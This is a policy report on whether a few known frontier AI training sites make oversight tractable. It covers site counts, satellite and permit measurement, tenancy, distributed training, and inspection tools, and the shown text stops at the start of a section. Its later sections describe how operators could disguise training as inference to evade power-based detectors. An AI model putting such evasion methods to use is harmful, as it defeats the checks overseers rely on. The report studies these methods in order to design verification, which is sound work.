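# Whether a few known training sites make frontier AI oversight tractable

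## The argument and the terms it rests on

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A small number of companies train them, on computers that fill whole data-center campuses, and the addresses of most of the largest campuses are public. One argument in AI governance is that if frontier training happens at a few known sites, officials could watch them, inspect them, and stop the work there in an emergency. Its premise is that governments have trouble overseeing software, which anyone can copy and send anywhere, but have long experience with big industrial plants. Whether officials could do this depends on computer engineering, law, and how companies and rival states behave under pressure.

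### What happens at a training site

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that start out random. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that set them. The computer feeds the model a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers usually follow with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights according to how the attempts score. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the steps after text prediction typically took much less computation than text prediction itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and electricity behind AI, expects the shift to "reasoning" models to keep increasing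 the computation used for reinforcement learning, so that gap may not last.

People in the field call this computation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, though newer models have come out since.

Training with that much compute requires such big buildings because a smaller cluster would take too long. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, made companies report any computing cluster in a single data center that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would need five million seconds, or 58 days, for Grok 4's training. Real clusters run below their peak, so the training would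 take some months. A developer could use a tenth as many chips and wait ten times as long, but that would take more than a year and a half. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so by the time the model was finished, new frontier models would be using more than ten times as much. Companies therefore buy more chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the requirement for a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the type of processor that does most AI work.

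Power demand follows from the chip count. Sastry and colleagues considered 20,000 H100s, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Eight of them in their standard housing draw 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. At the same ratio, 100,000 chips draw about 128 megawatts. That fits the record reasonably well. A chart in Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, built on Epoch AI's data, shows the largest single training run rising from well under one megawatt in the mid-2010s to over 100. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI forecast more than 4,000 megawatts for a leading run by 2030, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand* (2025).

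The chips also sit close together, on a single campus, because each works on its own share of the job and they must repeatedly pool their results before continuing. Slow links would leave expensive hardware idle. In this report, a site is one such campus, which may hold several buildings and several tenants. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) can already draw about 1,037 megawatts.

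Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, and each copy of the model needs much less hardware than training did. Barnett argues that a model trained on 100,000 GPUs can run on a cluster of a few. But serving millions of users takes many copies, and Sastry and colleagues reported that most AI compute already went to inference in 2024. A data center that is huge, hot and power-hungry therefore may not be training a model.

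A training run leaves behind a set of files. Barnett notes that the weights of the top openly released models take up about one terabyte, which would fit on a drive from an electronics shop. Developers also save checkpoints during training, which are copies of the partly trained model that let a run resume after a hardware failure or other interruption. Ordinary training therefore leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

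### Where the argument came from

Executive Order 14110 was an early example of compute governance, the practice of steering AI through the hardware it runs on. It required reports on computing clusters, including their locations, and required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Before that, the US government typically learned of a new model when its maker announced it.

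Sastry and eighteen colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, supplied the theory four months later. They credited T. Hwang with sketching compute's role in governance as early as 2018. They argued that AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and that the first two are easy to copy and hard to take back. Compute differs in four ways. It is detectable, because tens of thousands of chips need industrial buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and look up what each can do. And its supply chain is concentrated, with a single company making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. They compared compute to uranium, another physical bottleneck for a technology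 whose know-how spreads easily.

The argument from known sites relies on this work but stretches it. The 2024 paper used "concentration" to describe chip manufacturing, and a world with one chipmaker could still have ten thousand small data centers. Excludability belongs to whoever holds the hardware. A data center's operator can lock out a customer immediately, while a government can do so only through the operator or by force. Detectability is the property that concerns sites, but Sastry and colleagues wrote that finding a data center is not enough to identify the models inside it. To identify them, the owners would have to monitor and report how their machines are used, and distinguish AI work from other computing in the building.

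Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, distinguished the operator, which runs the site, from the developer, which trains the model and often rents the operator's machines. They proposed that operators act as intermediaries for the regulator, much as banks keep records and check identities under anti-money-laundering rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that international oversight can concentrate on five to ten companies because frontier AI "relies on huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". He thought the position better than the nuclear one. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. He also listed developments that would undo the argument,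 including large algorithmic improvements, the ability to spread training over many places, and an end to reliable gains from scale.

Official bodies took up the idea. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats the four properties almost word for word and adds a fifth, that compute is necessary. By 2026 the tone was more anxious. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, and that this makes tracking much easier. But his paper mostly lists ways governments could lose that advantage.

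### Watching, entering and stopping

A phrase like "governments can control the big data centers" covers at least three abilities. Monitoring means continuously collecting information about a site, from outside or inside. Inspection means that officials, or outsiders they appoint, go in and check what the site contains and does. Halting means stopping a training run. Belfield treats the three separately. His scheme starts with usage reports and adds inspections "in time", and he says separately that runs which break the rules should be halted.

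An invented campus, Harrow Flats, shows why the separation matters. It has three buildings and is run by a property company. An AI developer rents two of the buildings, which draw 130 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s. The third holds servers for banks and a hospital group. The energy ministry reads the grid meter every half hour and buys satellite pictures every week. (The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such pictures as one of several verification methods.) The monitoring works at little cost, so officials see each new cooling unit go in and know to within a few megawatts how hard the machines are working.

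Now the ministry suspects that the developer is training a model it promised not to train. The meter cannot show whether this is true. No statute lets officials inspect the site, and the operator's contract forbids it to discuss a tenant's business. Yet the operator probably could help. Heim and colleagues judge that operators can likely distinguish large-scale training from inference, and add up the compute a job has used, from billing and technical data, most of which they already hold. Answering more detailed questions, such as what data went into the model, would require access to the customer's own code and data.

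Suppose parliament changes the law, and inspectors go in and find the forbidden run. The new act lets the ministry impose fines but has no provision for stopping a computation. The operator could cut the power, but that would also shut down the hospital group's servers, which share the switchyard. The ministry's readings from Harrow Flats remain accurate throughout, but while the lawyers argue, the developer copies its latest checkpoint to rented chips abroad and continues the run there.

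The three abilities also do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before. A utility could cut power to a campus that no official had ever entered, without anyone learning what had been running there.

### The seven premises

Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following.

1. The sites are few and findable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a strong version: data centers with more than 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power are hard to hide, and governments could locate the large ones in days or weeks.
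2. Someone with access can tell what a site is doing. The access might be an inspector's visit, the operator's logs or a sensor on the hardware. It has to separate training from inference, and probably a permitted run from a forbidden one.
3. The law allows entry and a halt. These are two powers, and a government may hold either without the other.
4. People at the site can carry out the order in time. Somebody there must have the authority, the knowledge and the switch, and must finish before the harm that prompted the order.
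5. The halt stops what matters. If the worry is a model that is still months from completion, interrupting the run deals with it, at least for a while. If a checkpoint is already good enough to be dangerous, a few chips anywhere will run it.
6. Companies and governments would act. A legal power that no minister dares use, or an order that a company resists for six weeks, leaves the chips running.
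7. Nobody can do the same training unseen elsewhere, whether at one undeclared site or across many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in centralised, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile". Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of the researchers behind the 2024 work, are calmer. They told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough compute for frontier models, even counting several locations together.

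Not every policy needs all seven premises. A government that only wants to know who is training what does not need the power to halt training. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, needs findable sites but no right of entry. An emergency stop needs all seven premises. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, all seven would hold together 48 percent of the time. That figure should not be taken too seriously, since the premises are plainly connected (a government frightened enough to act would probably also change the law). But it does show how an argument can be much weaker than any of its individually plausible steps.

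The last premise also differs from the others in claiming that something does not exist. Complete information about every known campus would not establish it.

### What "tractable" means

Oversight is tractable if it is affordable, fast enough and hard to defeat. It does not have to be perfect.

Barnett's paper usefully separates developments that make restraint more expensive or intrusive from those that make it infeasible. For instance, if nobody trusts the devices that monitor chips, states could fall back on switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would work, but it would sacrifice all the economic value of inference. Beyond the expense, Sastry and colleagues warned that oversight could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever does the overseeing.

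How quickly a government must act depends on the event. A training run lasts months, so a government that takes two weeks to find the site has lost little time, but copying a terabyte of weights over a ten-gigabit link takes only about 13 minutes.

How hard oversight is to defeat depends on who is trying to defeat it. The opponent could be a domestic company with offices, auditors and nervous employees, or a foreign state with an intelligence service. Between states, oversight requires verification, meaning checks that the other side cannot easily falsify. Experts disagree widely about how feasible this is. For verification devices built into chips, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds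 that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on data-center AI within a few years.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly building a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's large model of 2024, would cost roughly $441 million under the limits of one proposed treaty. A regime that leaves this route open is imperfect, but it may still be tractable, since few groups can spend that much on AI hardware without somebody noticing the purchases. The number of such gaps a government can accept depends on what it is trying to prevent. Barnett concedes that close monitoring of training matters less to regimes built on legal liability or company reporting, which accept lower assurance. He is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe or help build other models that could, and for those, missing even one training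 run might be unacceptable.

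## How few the training sites are and how they are found

The main public evidence on the first premise is Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers. At the end of November 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity their computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other equipment raise the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they run AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and stand close together, usually within 10 kilometers.

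These are the five largest sites by power. The last column gives compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance.

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
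| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These figures are estimates, and they change. A few days earlier, Epoch AI listed 96 sites, estimated Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and ranked New Carlisle first. Epoch AI says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is 890 to 1,744 megawatts, so outsiders cannot be sure which of the top two sites is larger. This hardly matters for oversight, since both are clearly big enough for a giant training run.

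Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the database's share of the world's AI compute at 46 percent in early December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is missing because of Epoch AI's own choices. It looks mainly for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts when complete and that opened in 2024 or later, and it started with the United States. But it also acknowledges that smaller sites are harder to find and could add up to a lot of compute. The list grew from 13 sites in Epoch AI's launch announcement of November 2025 to 86 in September 2026, and some of that growth came from better searching rather than new construction.

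Most of the missing chips are probably not used for frontier training, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to frontier developers. Counting the sites that could hold a leading run is a better test. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from late 2025, put the hardware behind Grok 4 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents and projected that the largest run two years later would need about 2.5 million. A leading run in late 2026, halfway along that curve, would need about 500,000, or fewer if developers let their runs last longer. At least six sites have that many: the five in the table and Google's Pryor (North).

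The count of six covers only sites at the leading edge, which keeps moving. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The average site in the database now has about 159 megawatts. With chips as efficient as Abilene's, that would be enough for nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice what Grok 4 needed. A government would have to watch only a handful of sites to cover the biggest run of the year, but dozens to also cover repeats of last year's biggest run.

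### Finding a site and measuring it

Epoch AI's search for a data center usually begins with a company announcement, a news report, another database or a social media post. It learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing that some were in Madison County, the researchers checked satellite images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because Amazon had built similar ones in Indiana. They sometimes find other sites by chance, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

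Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation outside the building distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists advises that an equally large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. In the same study, the federation doubts that an analyst could reliably pick out even a very large data center without already knowing roughly where it was, because the buildings can look too generic. In practice, then, analysts have needed somebody to mention a site before they could find it. This is a much bigger problem with anyone deliberately hiding a data center than with companies that advertise their campuses.

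In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute when they run. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Operators often size the backup to carry the site's full load, so adding up the generators' capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power, though at the largest sites the backup increasingly covers much less. Permits also record plans, which companies may change or exceed. At Colossus 1, xAI's first large site in Memphis, the available permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35.

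Satellite images taken over several months show what a company has built. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten meters, are detailed enough to date when land was cleared and when buildings appeared. The Federation of American Scientists used such a sequence to check the claims of Khazna, which is building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel only neared completion around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026.

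To get from pictures to megawatts, analysts count cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and the site has to release that heat outdoors. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less are sharp enough to show the individual fans. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that the type of unit, the number and width of its fans and its floor area give an estimate of the heat it can remove. Then:

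IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling also removes heat from lights and power supplies. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same figure under standard industry conversions.

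Based on specifications alone, the model's estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, though they have come out between 77 and 118 percent of reference values. Misidentifying the equipment is a greater risk. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

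Information from utilities provides another check. The Memphis utility published the capacity of the substations serving Colossus 1, including a new 150-megawatt one, and an analyst could guess that a third substation of similar size would also carry about 150 megawatts. The utility's announcement of a further 150 megawatts confirmed this. But a company can also generate its own electricity. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy projects, reports 300 megawatts of grid power at Colossus 1. It reports none at Colossus 2, which has about 1,300 megawatts of its own generation, so someone relying on grid filings would have missed the largest AI data center in the world.

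The last step converts power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead accounts for the memory, networking and ordinary processors that surround each AI chip. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The analyst also has to know which chip the site uses, and usually infers this from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can make the compute estimate badly wrong. In the table, New Carlisle uses about 1.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Abilene about 0.81, so the same electricity supports over 50% more compute at Abilene.

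### Colossus 2 in numbers

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows that site from the first clearing of land in February 2025. An image from 8 September showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. It also showed several gas turbines, not yet fully connected, just across the state line in Mississippi. By 19 October the turbines looked ready, and Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to around then.

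SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026, later said in the prospectus for its share sale that this cluster had about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of power. Epoch AI takes the 210 megawatts to mean the servers alone and multiplies by 1.14 to get 239 megawatts of IT power. It counts each processor as roughly 2.5 H100s, which gives 278,000 H100-equivalents for the cluster.

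A second cluster, with 110,000 processors and 220 megawatts, was in place by April 2026. By June SpaceX had added at least 220,000 more processors and 400 megawatts, bringing the servers' total to about 830 megawatts. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 946 megawatts, the figure in the database until late November. The outdoor equipment provides a separate check. The cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900, both within about 10 percent of the server total.

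This is a favorable case because a company that wanted to sell shares had published its chip count in a prospectus. Without the prospectus, an outsider who correctly guessed the type of chip could have divided the site's 850 megawatts of cooling by its 2.15 kilowatts per processor to estimate about 395,000 processors. That would still have been a good estimate, since the company's figures imply 440,000.

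### Horinger, where documents are scarce

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test. Ben Cottier's November 2026 study, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, estimated its compute at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, or about 5.5 percent using the later figure for Colossus 2. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images and some company and local government statements, but no prospectus to check its chip count against.

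Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses small visual signs to judge whether each building is operating. It counts Building 1 as operating from June 2025 because the building was structurally complete and some of its cooling fans had left colored smears in the picture, which suggested they were turning. In March 2026, water vapor was visible over Building 1's towers. Building 4 also had towers by then, but there was no vapor and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't count it until May, when its fans were moving and cars were parked in front. With Building 5 running in August, the campus reached 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

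The power estimate is well supported. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the study, gives 286 megawatts for the four buildings with dense cooling, three of which are operating. The substation could carry 304 megawatts and the backup generators could supply 230, both within about 20 percent of the cooling estimate.

The estimate of about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips is less certain. Epoch AI derived it from Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation, and assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, which is the reported average for the whole Horinger district. The roofs of these particular buildings would look the same whether Huawei had filled them or left them half empty.

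Horinger is also little evidence that analysts can find undisclosed sites, because Huawei had announced the campus and officials held a ceremony when work began in October 2023. The study does show that analysts can measure a large Chinese site from orbit once they know where it is. China's total compute is much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates that both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which Horinger would be 3 percent, but its author would be shocked if the number were accurate much beyond an order of magnitude. The main unknowns are smuggled chips and computers that Chinese firms rent abroad.

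### Who uses a site, and what runs on it

Knowing a site can mean knowing where it is, how large it is, who uses it or what runs on it. Pictures and permits are good evidence of location and size but poor evidence of users and workloads, which leave hardly any trace outdoors.

Some of Epoch AI's entries do not firmly identify who uses a site. *Google Omaha* gives the campus 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user, but labels this "speculative". *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on a Chinese site of 221 megawatts, gives even the owner of the chips as a guess, possibly ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Epoch AI names no user for Horinger.

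Visiting a data center does not necessarily reveal who uses it. Analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis visited the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia in September 2026, where they saw a new power system operating in one of the halls and learned details of the transformers, batteries and wind farms. Yet Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, which reports their findings, describes the customers only as two unnamed internet companies.

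The Federation of American Scientists found that ordinary satellite images of a finished site show little sign of activity beyond parked vehicles, which indicate only that staff are probably present. A site's power capacity is also an unreliable guide to how much computing it is doing, because data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of capacity on average. The heat-sensing satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can resolve details of 3.5 meters, which may be enough to show which halls are in heavy use. But heat alone would not distinguish training from inference.

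### A campus owned by one AI company and rented to another

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* reports that, according to SpaceX's filing, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic got more than 300 megawatts of capacity, and the deal expanded to Colossus 2 later that month.

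The widely reported $1.25 billion is now out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's prospectus with the one Anthropic filed in October. Anthropic's describes two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Within five months, the price had more than doubled and the exit date had moved. Satellite images would not have shown either change. Outsiders know these terms because both companies were preparing to sell shares and had to tell investors about their large contracts. If both had stayed private, the public record might have held little more than a few posts on X.

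Even with two filings, it is unclear how the companies divide the machines. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, Anthropic took the full capacity of Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs, and said it would use the compute to serve Claude subscribers, but the same chips could train a model. Epoch AI lists three users at Colossus 2: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor, and SpaceXAI. International Business Times UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* quotes SpaceX's prospectus as saying that the company has enough capacity for its own training and inference as well as its customers' needs. None of these accounts specifies which halls each company uses, or whether the split changes from week to week.

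The database can list the wrong tenant for a given date. Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, twenty months before the rental began, presumably because it applies the current tenant to an earlier date. The error doesn't affect a chart of computing capacity, but an official using the table to investigate a 2024 training run would start by questioning the wrong company.

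At least three of the five largest sites, including Colossus 2, do work for a developer that does not own them. Amazon owns New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses it. Oracle owns Abilene, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses it. An official who knows only a site's owner therefore often does not know who is training there, and Epoch AI notes that companies often keep the arrangements for a particular data center secret.

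### One model trained on several campuses

A company with several campuses could link them and train one model across all of them. The training run would then have no single address, though the sites would be no harder to find. Epoch AI's site count would not show this, because it usually treats two buildings 9 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and two campuses in different states as two sites, even if they share a run. From above, campuses sharing a run would look the same as campuses working separately. The count of six sites large enough for a leading run would then understate how many places could host one, since a company could combine smaller sites. The number of companies is a more reliable limit, because Heim and Pilz's count of about a dozen already allows for such combinations.

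In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that training at one site would remain the norm for two more years, because single sites were growing fast enough and a network between sites adds points of failure. It called this far from certain, since a company that spreads its training across sites can use spare electricity wherever it finds some.

SpaceX's experience partly supports the cautious view. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, and rented the site out as a result. Elon Musk said the company did not need all its capacity. These explanations may both be true. An older chip at one campus can slow a shared job just as a slow link can, so distance accounts for only part of the trouble. A company that used the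 same chips at both campuses would avoid the mismatch.

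## What inspectors at a site could learn

Outsiders can find a large data center and estimate its size, but they usually cannot tell what its machines are doing. The argument's second premise is that someone with access to the site could. Whether the law would let inspectors in is a separate question, and legal access is assumed for now.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, break the task into four checks:

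- The developer's models and outputs really came from the computations it declared.
- Those models, data and code meet the rule, for instance by passing a safety test.
- The site did no other large computation.
- No hidden site exists where the forbidden work could happen.

A visit can help with all but the last. The instruments inspectors might bring vary a lot in how much access they need, and not all of them exist.

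| Instrument | What it can show | Access it needs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | How many chips the site has, and that they stay there | The halls | Usable now |
| Tamper-proof enclosures | That nobody has opened or altered a server | The servers | Design work remains |
| Bandwidth limits | That groups of chips cannot efficiently share a large run | Network hardware | Proposed, using mostly existing technology |
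| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Whatever staff know and are willing to tell | Staff | Usable now |
| Power sensors | That chips did undeclared work, or work resembling training | Chip power cables or the site's supply | Tested on single chips and in simulation |
| Network taps | What data moved between chips or across the site's boundary | Network cables | Proposed |
| Log sampling | That a sample of outputs came from the declared model | Logs, weights and code | Proposed |
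| Recomputation | That a declared job gives the declared result | Weights, data, code and a trusted computer | Feasible for inference, but the trusted facility does not exist |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, while only three include rerunning declared work.

### Counting chips and checking the wiring

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count its AI chips, and set up cameras to check that none leave. Some of this could be done by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes walkthroughs in which an auditor directs someone at the site, and rates the method "relatively established" but "relatively invasive".

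Between visits, inspectors could rely on seals to show whether anyone has opened a cabinet. A seal that can resist tampering by a determined government is harder to make. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

By counting a site's chips, inspectors could estimate the most computing it can do. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, so 1,000 of them at full speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could rule out such a site as the location of a whole frontier run. Scher and Thiergart warn, though, that sites with around 5,000 chips might pool their work, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites too. At Harrow Flats, the invented campus with 100,000 H100s, a chip count would rule out very little, since the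 chips could in theory reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

The wiring is more informative, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas chips that serve users mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference, for example by grouping a site's chips in sets of 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow ones to everything outside. Each set could still answer users efficiently but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but would not need to see the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications to existing technology would probably be enough. However, a site built this way would be impractical for any large-scale training, so the method suits a ban better than a rule that permits some runs and forbids others.

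### Asking the people who work there

Staff can tell inspectors what a computation was for, which no sensor can detect. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs and interviews as two of their six "layers" of verification. They consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, and note that they have precedents. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to work for verifying a wide range of claims, from how a company develops its models to how many chips a factory makes.

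How well whistleblower programs and interviews would work depends on who is hiding the run. Baker and colleagues say that a whistleblower program's success depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and that an interview's success depends on how well people can lie. A domestic company that hides a months-long run from its regulator has to trust engineers who can resign and take another job, whereas a state can choose its staff for loyalty and threaten their families. To protect whistleblowers from that kind of suppression, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping their reports confidential and narrow in scope. They also mention better lie detection, but warn that governments could abuse it.

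### Reading the power supply

Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns power consumption. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described programs called classifiers, which sort workloads by type and had recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated. It added that nobody had systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise its work. Several researchers ran such tests within the next few months.

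In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 openly released language models and 25 other kinds of workload. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models excluded from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which never happens in inference.

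They then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested their improved classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three but not of that one. It caught at least 99 percent of the samples for three disguises and between 48 and 88 percent for the hardest. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer who evaded detection would still need more computing time.

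Chips also report their own power use and activity, so inspectors could use those readings instead of a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier on such readings in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. But the operator's software collects the readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it could invent them or replay old ones. An outside probe avoids this problem but requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

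This kind of classifier depends on inspectors guessing which disguises an operator might use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids this by recording the chip's current during its declared work and raising an alarm whenever later readings look different. On one H200, the method caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

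Its weak point is the reference recording. If the operator manages to train a model during the recording, the monitor can end up treating training as normal and will not flag it. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor on known training that closely resembles whatever the operator might hide. Kimpson compares this with checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

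An alarm from this monitor also shows only that the work was undeclared, so someone would have to investigate each one. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. It also flagged a run that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. The test covered one chip running one small model, whereas Harrow Flats has 100,000 chips.

A single meter on a site's power supply would be much cheaper. In large training runs, the chips typically pause about once a second to pool their results, and the site's power rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. It still caught 87 percent of runs within a day when they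 used the most effective disguise tested. In a small-scale experiment, training a model equally well with that disguise took 93 percent more compute.

The detection results come from simulated power data, because real measurements of whole sites are proprietary. Some legitimate work, such as large batches of inference, can produce a similar rhythm and set off the detector. A battery between the meter and the chips, which an operator might install only to reduce strain on the electricity grid, could smooth the rhythm away. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter on the chips' side of the battery, so inspectors would need to know how the site's power system is laid out before they could trust a flat reading.

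### Checking the declared work

Sensors can pick up signs of undeclared activity at a site, but inspectors have to examine data to check that the declared work is genuine.

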